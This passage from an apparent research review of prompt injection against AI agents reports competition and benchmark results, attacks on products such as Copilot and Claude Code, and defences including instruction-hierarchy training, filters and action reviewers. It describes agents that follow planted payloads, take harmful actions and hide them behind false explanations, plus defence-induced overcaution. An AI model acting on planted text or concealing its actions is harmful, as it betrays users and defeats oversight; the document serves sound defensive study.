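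A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's final response on up to three criteria. One criterion was always that the response gave no sign of the injection or the harm. Some scenarios also required a false explanation, such as presenting a destructive command as routine maintenance. Thirty-two scenarios used both checks, seven used only the program, and two used only the language model. So in most scenarios, an attack counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but its final response hinted at the injection or the harm.

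The headline rates therefore understate how often the agents did something harmful. Dziemian and colleagues also report what share of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second. Dividing the headline rate by that share gives the estimated rate of harmful actions in the last column. The estimate is rough because nine scenarios used only one check.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Harmful actions that also passed the check on the answer | Attempts that led to the harmful action |
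|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | 53% | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | 42% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | 37% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | 24% | 2% |

Of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest headline rate and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest. Gemini's headline rate was seventeen times that of Opus, but it took harmful actions only about eight times as often. When Opus took the harmful action, its answer failed the second check about three times in four. Some of those answers would have alerted a careful reader, and others may only have lacked the required false explanation, but in every case the action had already happened.

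Repeated attempts helped the attackers. In the main results, which exclude four scenarios from a pilot round, at least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded most often in the tool scenarios (4.8 per cent of attempts), followed by graphical interfaces (3.1 per cent) and coding (2.5 per cent).

Attacks that gave the agent a script for its answer succeeded 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.0 per cent for those that told it to act silently. The difference may come from who used each method and where. Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model and turned them into a benchmark. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time on the other models, while none of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't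 know which model a victim uses would do best to practise on the one that is hardest to attack.

The set-up favoured the attacker. Participants could read the whole conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to cause, and the organisers had asked for the providers' filters to be off. Reasoning before acting was also off for all but three models, which may have raised some attack success rates. In the rerun, attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 35 per cent of the time without reasoning and 30 per cent with it. The lack of reasoning can't explain the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had reasoning on.

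Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability in a single turn. This is reasonable with respect to the attacker's knowledge, but the rates are averages over all attempts, including those by beginners, and a skilled attacker who can rehearse would do better than the average. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 per cent of the activity.

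The competition also provides little evidence about long runs. The organisers wrote the earlier conversation in advance, the payload came at its end, and the agent had one turn to respond, though it could make several tool calls in that turn. The competition did not test whether longer runs make concealment easier, but they might, because one harmful call would be harder to find in the log and the closing message would have more legitimate work to report.

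### The case for approval and the case for fewer prompts

Official guidance favours human approval for some agent actions. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cyber-security agency, announced guidance written with the NSA and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The text, published as the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), calls for human approval before any high-impact action, and for checkpoints where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. It also advises organisations to grade actions by their possible impact, likelihood and reversibility.

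The guidance also recommends that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs approval. This may be the most important point for injection, because if the agent decides when to ask, a payload that convinces it that a payment is routine also stops it from asking for approval.

In one scenario from the guidance, which is close to the invoice case, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses the agent's broad access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents can outpace human monitoring and that their logs are long and repetitive. These are reasons to have agents ask for approval before they act instead of relying on a review afterwards. The agencies base this advice on professional judgement and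 don't measure how often approval stops a bad action.

The case against frequent approval prompts comes mainly from companies that make coding agents. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, an article from the coding company Cursor, Gomes and McPeak write that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Companies like Cursor and Anthropic benefit when their agents work with fewer interruptions, but the fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's study supports their argument. Unnecessary prompts take time and may also make people less likely to notice the one that matters.

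The joint guidance doesn't ask for approval of every file an agent reads, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems, so their positions are closer than they seem. They differ more over the ordinary actions in between. The *Agentic AI addendum introduction* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency allows a looser arrangement called "human-on-the-loop", in which the system runs by itself while people observe and intervene when needed. That can work when errors build up slowly, as in a long series of file edits, but not for a single transfer of money.

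### Which actions approval can protect

Approval is most useful for consequential actions that are rare enough for a person to consider each one and that software can hold until someone answers. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of its customers' tool calls were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times in 1,000 calls. The invoice agent is unusual because a quarter of its calls are payments, so its owner would do better to approve changes of account than every payment.

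This kind of check suits paying a new account, deleting records, publishing something and sending a file to an outsider. It also suits changing the supplier list, which moves no money but determines where next month's payment goes, and which the owner can easily reverse before then.

The facts in an approval prompt should come from a source the attacker can't write to. If the injected agent explains why it wants to pay, it may repeat the attacker's story in its own words. The manager in Giskard's example approved the payment based on such a recommendation. The payment software can avoid this by building the prompt from its own records and showing the old and new account numbers side by side.

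Requiring a person to approve actions does little to control what the agent reads. Nobody can usefully approve the opening of 61 emails, attachments and web pages, and the payload enters the context as soon as the agent opens the item that contains it. Approval also doesn't protect an answer that the user will act on, such as a comparison of suppliers based on a false rating, because the agent takes no consequential action for anyone to approve.

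Staged attacks are harder for a human reviewer to detect than for a program with the right records. In the refund case that Liu, Han and colleagues describe, an approval prompt would have shown the reviewer only correct details. To detect the attack, the reviewer would have had to ask the payment provider whether the earlier refund had bounced.

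## How vulnerable current agents are, in tests and in use

AI companies have since replaced most of the models in the studies described so far, and in most tests the newer models resist planted text much better. The size of the improvement depends heavily on the attacker. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, followed about four payloads in 1,000 on a benchmark of known attacks. But when an attacking model had trained on the test tasks, 91 per cent of its attempts on a coding agent running Opus 5 succeeded.

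Most published figures that break down injection success rates by kind of agent come from Anthropic. In early 2026, VentureBeat compared what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic publish. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 included scores on injection benchmarks but did not break down success rates by kind of agent or show how they changed with repeated attempts. Google's model card for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models without giving absolute rates. Anthropic publishes success rates by kind of agent and for repeated attempts, and also compares its models with those of its competitors. It has an interest in the results of those comparisons, although they use attacks collected by the security firm Gray Swan.

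### Known attacks on new models

Since the competition described in the previous section, Gray Swan has run further rounds with new scenarios and kept the attacks that worked on several models, which it can then try on newer ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports results for 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, covering coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or make a payment. The table gives the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

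| Model | Maker | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time on Opus 5 and 3.1 per cent of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol, about 15 times as often.

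Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses a larger version of the benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The rate within 15 attempts was 4.8 per cent for Opus 5, up from 2.0 on the earlier version, and 6.5 per cent for Fable 5, up from the 2.8 reported by The Decoder. The new attacks and scenarios probably explain most of the increase, though the test conditions also changed.

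Attacks succeeded least often against Fable 5.1, at a rate of 0.1 per cent for one attempt, 0.7 per cent within ten and 1.0 per cent within 15. These rates are based on five successes in about 7,100 runs, so a handful more would have changed them noticeably. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 4.1 per cent of the time on graphical interfaces, 0.3 per cent in coding and never in tool use. Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2 per cent, and most of the others were between 24 and 53 per cent.

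Comparisons between companies are only rough. The Claude models ran without filters aimed at injection, while the other models ran through their makers' public services, which may have had such filters. Models attacked during the competitions also tend to do worse, because people wrote some of the attacks to target them. Anthropic therefore treats its July figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro as not comparable, and it left such models out of its September comparison. Both comparisons predate OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

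Comparisons over time are similarly difficult because the tests change. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63 per cent after 100. The rate for Opus 5 after ten attempts was 3.6 per cent, but Gray Swan used a different test, so the difference does not establish a ninefold improvement. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic stopped reporting an older one because several generations of its models had scored at or near the maximum.

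### Coding agents and a stronger attacker

A model that resists familiar attacks may still be vulnerable to new ones, so Anthropic also uses Shade, the adaptive attack tool behind the earlier Opus 4.6 figures. For the coding test, Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 scenarios against older Claude models. It then runs the trained attacker on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In September it added a second attacker, trained for longer on more varied attacks.

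The next table gives Anthropic's results for models that reasoned at length before acting. The probes in the last column are filters that inspect tool results before the model acts on them.

| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker, attempts | Stronger attacker, scenarios | Stronger attacker with probes, attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% |
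| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% |

Sonnet 5's attack success rate rose more than sixtyfold from one attacker to the next, so a low rate against one attacker does not guarantee a low rate against another. The probes stopped most of the stronger attacks on the other three models, but an attacker with 200 attempts could usually get past them. On Opus 5, at least one attempt succeeded in every scenario even with the probes on.

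Most of the responses behind the figures for Fable 5.1 came from a different model. Anthropic has separate filters against misuse of its models for cyber-attacks and biological weapons. When one of these filters blocks a request to Fable 5.1, an older model, usually Opus 4.8, answers instead. This fallback model gave 95 per cent of the valid responses in the test with the older attacker and about 64 per cent in the test with the stronger one. All the successful attacks in both tests were against the fallback model. Fable 5.1 resisted all 2,826 of the stronger attacker's attacks that it answered itself.

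That is a good result, but the attacks that triggered the filter may have been the most effective, and the test doesn't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

The arrangement may also help attackers, because a payload that looks like part of a cyber-attack can switch the agent to a model that is easier to steer. The overall figures imply that Opus 4.8 followed nearly nine in ten of the stronger attacks that reached it. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

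The switch to an older model also makes the July and September figures hard to compare. In July, when the test did not include the switch, the older attacker succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts on Opus 5. In September the figure was 2.7 per cent, with Opus 4.8 giving 57 per cent of the responses. Gray Swan had also found that, in its earlier tests, the Claude 5 runs it had labelled as having no extended reasoning had used it.

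Anthropic released the current version of Fable, 5.2, in November. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but only approved organisations can use Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, notes that Mythos has more permissive safeguards than Fable, mainly in biology and cyber-security. Filters in those two areas caused the switches to older models in September, so Mythos could have a different injection rate from Fable.

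Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well, because they usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both reasons apply less to a product such as Claude Code, because an attacker can practice on their own copy.

### Browser and computer-use agents

To test browser agents, Anthropic had professional testers develop attacks against Opus 4.7 and then tried the same attacks on other models. The test has 129 web environments, each built so that the agent sees the attack, and a program checks whether the attack succeeded. The next table combines the results Anthropic published with Opus 4.8 in May and with Opus 5 in July. All the models reasoned at length and faced ten attempts per environment.

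| Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Attempts that succeeded, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 40.0% | 78% | 4.2% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 63% | 0.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 55% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.7% | 9% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.9% | 7% | 0% |

Safeguards improved along with the models. In the last column, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were tested with the safeguards Anthropic used in May. The other three models were tested with auto mode, which combines the probes with a second filter that blocks dangerous tool calls. When Anthropic retested Opus 4.8 with auto mode, only one attempt in 1,290 succeeded.

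The figures for unprotected models still matter because a company that builds its own browser agent on one of these models may not have equivalent filters. Anthropic's product, Claude Cowork, always runs with the probes.

In September, Anthropic reported that attacks on Fable 5.1 across 110 environments succeeded in 2.6 per cent of attempts without safeguards. Of the 29 successes, 21 came after a switch to an older model. No attacks succeeded with auto mode.

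A model that resists attacks well in one kind of work may do badly in another. Mythos 5 was the second most resistant model in Gray Swan's July comparison, but without safeguards it followed almost a third of the browser attacks. Extended reasoning made Opus 4.8 less likely to follow an attack in coding (7.0 per cent of attempts, compared with 17.4 without it) but more likely to do so in a browser (31.5 per cent, compared with 17.8).

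Agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface have become more resistant, though not steadily. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.46 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.7, 7.1 per cent on Opus 4.8, and 0.18 per cent on Opus 5 when Anthropic retested it in September. On Fable 5.1, two attempts out of 2,800 succeeded. Opus 4.8 was a more capable agent than Opus 4.7, but attacks on it succeeded about fifteen times as often in this test.

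The two kinds of test also give different results for which agents are most at risk. Graphical interfaces were Fable 5.1's weak point on the Gray Swan benchmark and coding was almost safe, but the Shade results were the reverse. The switch to an older model explains some of this, since it happened far more often in coding. Differences in the attacks and scenarios may explain the rest, so the figures can't be used to rank coding, browser and computer-use agents in general.

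Opus 5.5 followed in late September, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant to injection than Opus 5. Its *System Card* (2026) reports similar or better results than Opus 5 on every injection test, but warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. In separate tests of deliberate misuse, where the malicious requests come from the user rather than from planted text, Opus 5.5 refused less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated.

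### A deployed agent with real accounts

Zhao and colleagues ran their LivePI tests on a working installation of OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own machines, because a simulated mailbox can record that an agent tried to send a message but not whether a real message would have arrived. They gave the agent a server, a live browser, a Gmail account, accounts on WhatsApp, Slack and Telegram, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a limited balance. Their payloads were meant to make it leak protected information, weaken security settings, run unsafe code, send out a summary of the inbox or transfer cryptocurrency.

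Of the 169 cases, 50 used email, 50 a document on the server, 50 a tutorial on a public web page, 15 group chats, and 4 code repositories or packages. Some payloads were plain and others were disguised. One technique put the harmful request at the end of an ordinary to-do list, and another included a made-up record of earlier approvals.

The group chats greatly raise the overall rates, because all 15 of those attacks succeeded on every model. The lowest overall rate, 10.7 per cent, corresponds to 18 successes, only three of which came from the other 154 attacks. The highest, 29.6 per cent, corresponds to 50 successes, 35 of them outside the group chats. Without the group chats, the rates range from about 2 to 23 per cent, rather than from 11 to 30 per cent.

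Group chats might also be the easiest weakness to repair. The agent followed instructions from unverified group members, and without changing the model, developers could limit whose messages count as instructions. The other weakness that Zhao and colleagues stress is harder to remove. The agents followed planted instructions that were mixed in with the steps of a legitimate task, and an agent normally sees a similar mix of instructions and steps during a long job.

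Zhao and colleagues also tested a two-layer defence using GPT-5.3-Codex. One layer filters incoming text, and the other checks each tool call against a fixed policy and allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. With both layers in place, no attack in the benchmark reached its goal before human review. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the defence interrupted 1 per cent of 899 tool calls.

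The researchers designed this defence for their own benchmark and warn against reading the result as a general guarantee. Attacks also count as intercepted when the policy refers them to a person, who might approve them, as people often did in Yan's study.

### Whether browser injection is solved

After the July results, The Decoder suggested that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection for browser agents, but noted that the result depends on auto mode. Schneier (2026) used more modest wording in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

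Attacks that worked on Opus 4.7 in 40 per cent of attempts stopped working within a few months, which is a reason for optimism. Both the models and the filters contributed to the improvement, so it doesn't depend on a single mechanism. Tests of Fable 5.1 in a second set of environments then gave the same result.

However, the testers developed these attacks against Opus 4.7 and did not revise them after seeing how Opus 5 or auto mode responded. The result shows that old attacks no longer work, which is useful because many real attackers will copy them. It provides much less information about an attacker who studies the current product. In the coding test, changing the attacker was enough to raise the rate for Opus 5 from 2.7 to 91 per cent.

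Even if the 129 environments were a random sample of the attacks a browser agent might meet, attacks could still succeed in up to about 2.3 per cent of environments, despite zero successes in the test. The sample was not random, because the testers could include only attacks they had thought of.

At a conference in July, Cat Wu of Anthropic said of the defences for Claude Code, the company's coding agent, "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injections against Opus 5 in auto mode, in 72 scenarios with ten runs each.

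On 26 August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Claude Code, running Opus 5 in auto mode, to execute harmful code. The main version worked in three of five runs, and two variants worked in three of five and four of five. Rehberger cautions that the samples are small. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate between about 15 and 95 per cent.

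The two results are compatible. The commissioned evaluation measured an average over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one attack that worked, which is all a real attacker needs.

OpenAI's position is therefore better supported than the claim that injection is solved, even for browser agents. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that injection will persist also supports OpenAI's position. Defenses have still improved, and an attacker who plants a familiar command on a web page now has very little chance of success against the best-protected browser agents.

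### Three attacks on products, step by step

Rehberger's attack is one of several that researchers have demonstrated on products in use. In June 2025, Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. In 2026, the AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* described an attack on Claude Code and Codex that works when a user asks them to check an outside software library for security flaws. The next table shows the steps of each attack, from the planted text to the result.

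| | EchoLeak | AI Now Institute's attack | Rehberger's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | An email to an employee | Text spread through the library's source code | Material from outside the user's project |
| Change of plan | Copilot finds the email while answering a later question and follows it | A security check turns into running the attacker's code | The agent treats the attacker's material as part of the job |
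| Action | Internal data leaves inside a web address that loads automatically | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
| Person present? | Yes, but with nothing to approve | Nobody has to approve each action | Nobody has to approve each action |
| Harm | Demonstration; Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers | Demonstration | Demonstration |

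EchoLeak needed the employee to ask Copilot only one question. Copilot's answer carried the data out, so there was no separate step for the employee to approve.

In the other two cases, an automated check had replaced human approval of commands. The AI Now Institute's attack worked against Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's equivalent, auto-review, both on their standard settings. Willison (2026) reports in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that in a few of Rehberger's tests, the agent tried to stop the harmful code after it had started, but auto mode blocked it.

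The AI Now Institute's case also shows the limits of a good test score, because one of the models it used, Sonnet 5, had followed only 0.3 per cent of the older attacker's attempts in Anthropic's coding test. The task is also unusually exposed to attack. An agent that checks a suspicious library has to read text that an attacker may have written, and it often has permission to run code. Avoiding untrusted sources might protect another coding agent, but this one could not do its job without reading them.

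### How common real attacks are

None of these three demonstrations led to confirmed harm, and OWASP's low incident count suggests that few real attacks have been publicly documented.

Some payloads reach agents in ordinary use. The Daily Claude (2026), a newsletter that follows online forums, reported in August that a well-known website had served an injection to Claude Code, which detected it and did not follow it. This is one case from a forum, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens.

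Successful attacks are probably also more likely than failed ones to go unreported. An agent that refuses a payload may tell the user, who can post about it, but if the attack succeeds and the agent returns to its task, the user may never find out. A company that does find out may have reasons not to publish it. Nobody can work out the true frequency from public cases, because both the number of payloads agents encounter and the number they follow are unknown.

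Attackers could still find injection worthwhile at low success rates if each attempt costs almost nothing. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, each with an agent that summarises the mail. At the benchmark rates for a single attempt, and with no filters against injection, the email would compromise on average one agent if they all ran Fable 5.1, four if they ran Opus 5, and 31 if they ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the smaller version of the benchmark.

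These are averages, and results for individual emails would vary widely because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same emails. The benchmark attacks are also stronger than most that an ordinary inbox receives.

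## Training, filters and checks before an action

Developers can try to stop a payload by training the model to ignore it, by marking or filtering what tools return, or by reviewing each action before it runs. Each defence relies on a model's judgement, which can be wrong, and a long run requires many such judgements.

### Ranking instructions by source

Training comes first, before the agent reads anything. One aim is to teach the model an instruction hierarchy, a rule for which source wins when instructions conflict. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, give OpenAI's current order as system, developer, user and tool. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the set that satisfies the instructions of the $i$-th source, counting down from the highest. The responses still allowed after source $i$ are

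$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if any response satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The model therefore follows instructions from a lower-ranked source only if they don't conflict with those from a higher-ranked one. If the invoice agent's owner has forbidden it to send out contact details, it rejects a planted request for them. The packaging company's false account number doesn't conflict with anything the owner said, so the agent has no reason to reject it under this rule.

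To teach GPT-5 Mini the rule, Guo and colleagues had an attacking model write low-ranked messages meant to make GPT-5 Mini break a high-ranked instruction. The attacker tested each message on the current version of GPT-5 Mini and revised the message, so the attacks became harder as GPT-5 Mini improved. A short program graded the responses. Some training tasks were harmless requests that looked forbidden, and refusing them counted as a failure, so the model couldn't score well by refusing everything.

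The training raised the model's average score on 16 robustness tests from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent, and its score against people who adapted their attacks from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent. Many of the 16 tests involve conflicts between a user's instructions and those of the system or developer, so they are weaker evidence of robustness to injections in tool results. The training also slightly reduced the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older model, from 71 to 66 per cent.

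Labels can become less reliable during a long run. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) notes that a model trained to rank instructions by their labels gives text more influence once the software has put a privileged label on it. Claude Code inserts a compaction summary as a user message, so this training can help an attacker whose instructions end up in the summary. Even when the labels are correct, a model can internally give a lower-ranked request more weight than the instruction that should override it, according to *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

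SecAlign, the method behind two of the models in earlier sections, teaches models a simpler distinction, between the request and the data. Each training example contains a request, some data with a planted instruction, and two answers, one to the request and one to the planted instruction. Training raises the probability of the first answer relative to the second. The planted instructions come from templates or people, which limits their variety. The resulting resistance did not carry over from short texts to full papers.

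### More attacks, weaker agents

To get more varied training examples, developers run automatic attack tools against the agent, keep every payload that works, and train the agent on the collection. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *PIPETTE* whether a larger collection gives a safer agent. They ran two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 practice pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. Against the small model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69 per cent of the pairs and collected 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33 per cent and collected 4,282.

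The researchers then trained two models on each collection in two ways. In supervised training, the model learned to copy the actions it had taken when no payload was present. In reinforcement learning, it chose its own actions and earned a reward for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. The test used 40 new pairs and three unfamiliar attacks, two of which could revise a payload about 250 times. The table gives the success rate of whichever attack succeeded most often.

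| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's payloads | Trained on PISmith's larger collection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 15.0% | 20.0% |

In three of the four comparisons, the larger collection left the agent easier to hijack. Both columns show trained models, so the results don't compare training with no training. The largest gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, could be chance (p ≈ 0.1, Fisher's exact test), and the other gaps are one or two tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that the team chose these 40 pairs because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates apply to known weak spots.

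The likely cause is near-duplicate attacks. An attack tool is rewarded for success, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it reuses the trick on one task after another. Both tools have a mechanism to encourage variety, but it responds to differences in wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its mechanism by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of rewordings of one trick may learn to resist that trick but remain vulnerable to others.

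To check this, the researchers had a language model describe how each payload redirected the agent, and reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the list explained attacks from a separate collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2 while the number of payloads kept growing. PISmith's score stagnated or fell after the second of nine measurements.

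Their own tool, PIPETTE, adds a reward for new techniques:

$$r = h\,(1 - E)$$

Here $h$ is 1 if the payload worked and 0 if it didn't, and $E$ is how well the techniques found so far explain it. A reworded copy of an old trick has an $E$ near 1 and scores close to zero. PIPETTE collected 8,299 payloads against Qwen3-4B, more than either of the other tools. Training on its collections still gave the lowest rate in all four comparisons, between 2.5 and 20 per cent, so a large collection is not harmful in itself. The evidence that variety helps is still indirect, because the collections also differ in size and sampling. Removing the near-duplicates from PISmith's collection and training on the rest would be a cleaner test.

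Training can also make an agent overcautious. A model can defeat a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that stops whenever a document looks suspicious doesn't finish the user's task. After supervised training on RL-Hammer's payloads, Llama-3.1-8B completed 15 per cent of harmless tasks, down from 40 per cent. With PIPETTE's full training method, which also teaches the agent to check that each planned action serves the user's request, it completed 41 per cent.

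The same method helped gpt-oss-20b, which already had OpenAI's instruction hierarchy built in. The stronger of two adaptive attacks succeeded on 37 of the 40 pairs before the extra training and on 4 afterwards.

### Marking and filtering what tools return

The next defences work on each observation as it arrives. Marking only adds delimiters around the text. A filter returns the text unchanged, adds a warning or withholds it. He et al. compared several of these defences on Qwen3-4B, using five fixed attacks with one attempt per task.

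| Defence | Attack success rate | User's tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Delimiters | 29.1% | 43.3% | 57.7% |
| Request repeated after the data | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| Prompt Guard filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| PIPETTE training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

Delimiters barely helped, and made almost no difference against payloads that forged chat markers. The filters stopped far more attacks, but they discarded the whole of any observation they flagged. If a filter like this flagged the packaging company's attachment, the invoice agent would lose the genuine amount and order number along with the false account number, and could not pay the bill.

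A filter that adds a warning leaves the agent with the data it needs. Anthropic takes this kind of approach in its browser extension, where classifiers scan all untrusted content and adjust the model's behaviour when they detect an attack. The protection depends on the quality of the filter. Against Claude Opus 4.5, an adaptive attacker succeeded in 8.0 per cent of attempts with no filter, 7.6 per cent with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4 per cent with the improved ones.

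Marks have a particular weakness in a long run, because a compaction summary may keep a claim and drop the delimiters that set it apart. For filters, the main problem is false alarms. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless observations, and its errors are independent. Over 200 observations, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

In a harmless run of 200 observations, a filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless observations would raise two false alarms on average, and it would interrupt about 87 per cent of such runs. To interrupt only 5 per cent of them, it could flag no more than about one harmless observation in 3,900. A developer can usually reach that rate only by raising the filter's threshold, which lets more attacks through.

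In practice, false alarms probably cluster. A filter may repeatedly flag security reports that quote attacks and rarely flag anything else. Clustered false alarms would interrupt fewer runs than the same number spread evenly, but they might make some jobs impossible. The harm also depends on what happens after an alarm. A product that stopped 87 per cent of its long runs would be useless, but an unnecessary warning that lets the agent continue may do little harm.

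### Reviewing an action with its history

A reviewer checks a tool call after the agent proposes it and before the software runs it. The reviewer has to judge whether the action is justified, but doesn't have to recognise the payload.

ARGUS, the defence that Weng and colleagues published in May 2026 with their AgentLure benchmark, keeps a graph of which texts led to which actions. When the agent reads something new, a small model divides it into passages and labels each as benign or anomalous. For example, a claim in a bill that company policy requires a service charge is anomalous if no earlier step retrieved such a policy. The agent may still read the claim, but when it proposes a payment, ARGUS traces every value in the call back to the passages it came from. If a value depends on an anomalous passage, ARGUS checks whether the benign passages alone support the same value. It also checks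 whether the action stays within the user's request. ARGUS then either releases the action or blocks it and returns a hint about what to verify.

The next table compares ARGUS with two other defences on AgentLure. InjecGuard is a filter, and MELON is the method that reruns the agent with the user's task masked.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed | Harmless tasks with at least one block |
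|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | – |
| InjecGuard | 12.8% | 90.0% | 20.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 35.0% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 7.5% |

The benchmark has only 40 different user tasks, so 7.5 per cent is three tasks. Labelling passages provides most of the protection, since attacks succeeded 25 per cent of the time without it. Weng and colleagues also had people rewrite every payload, giving them full knowledge of ARGUS and a record of how it had handled the first version. The success rate rose only to 5.9 per cent, though it reached 15 per cent for payloads sent in messages between agents. Each payload was rewritten once and retested once, which is a much weaker test than hundreds of attempts.

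In *Blocking at the Boundary* (October 2026), Liu and colleagues tested ARGUS and other reviewers on the staged attacks they had built against Claude Code and Codex. They extracted 3,112 actions from the attacked runs and matching clean runs, and judged that 1,140 advanced an attack. For each action, the reviewer received the agent's starting instructions and permissions, the user's request, all earlier messages, tool calls and results, and the complete proposed action. It did not receive the agent's private reasoning or anything that happened later.

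The repeated refund shows why the history matters. Its details were all correct, and only in the earlier steps is it visible that the reason for paying again came from a note attached to another refund's response.

Liu and colleagues' own reviewer, Path-Aligned Attribution (PAA), breaks an action into parts, such as the payee and the amount. For each part, it identifies which text supplied the value and which text led the agent to choose it. Copying an amount from an outside note is a normal use of data, but if the agent issues a refund because the note says one is due, the note is controlling the agent's decision. PAA blocked the refund because the user's request didn't authorize the agent to base that decision on the note, and other evidence in the run contradicted the note. That was enough reason to hold the money, although PAA hadn't established whether the earlier refund had bounced.

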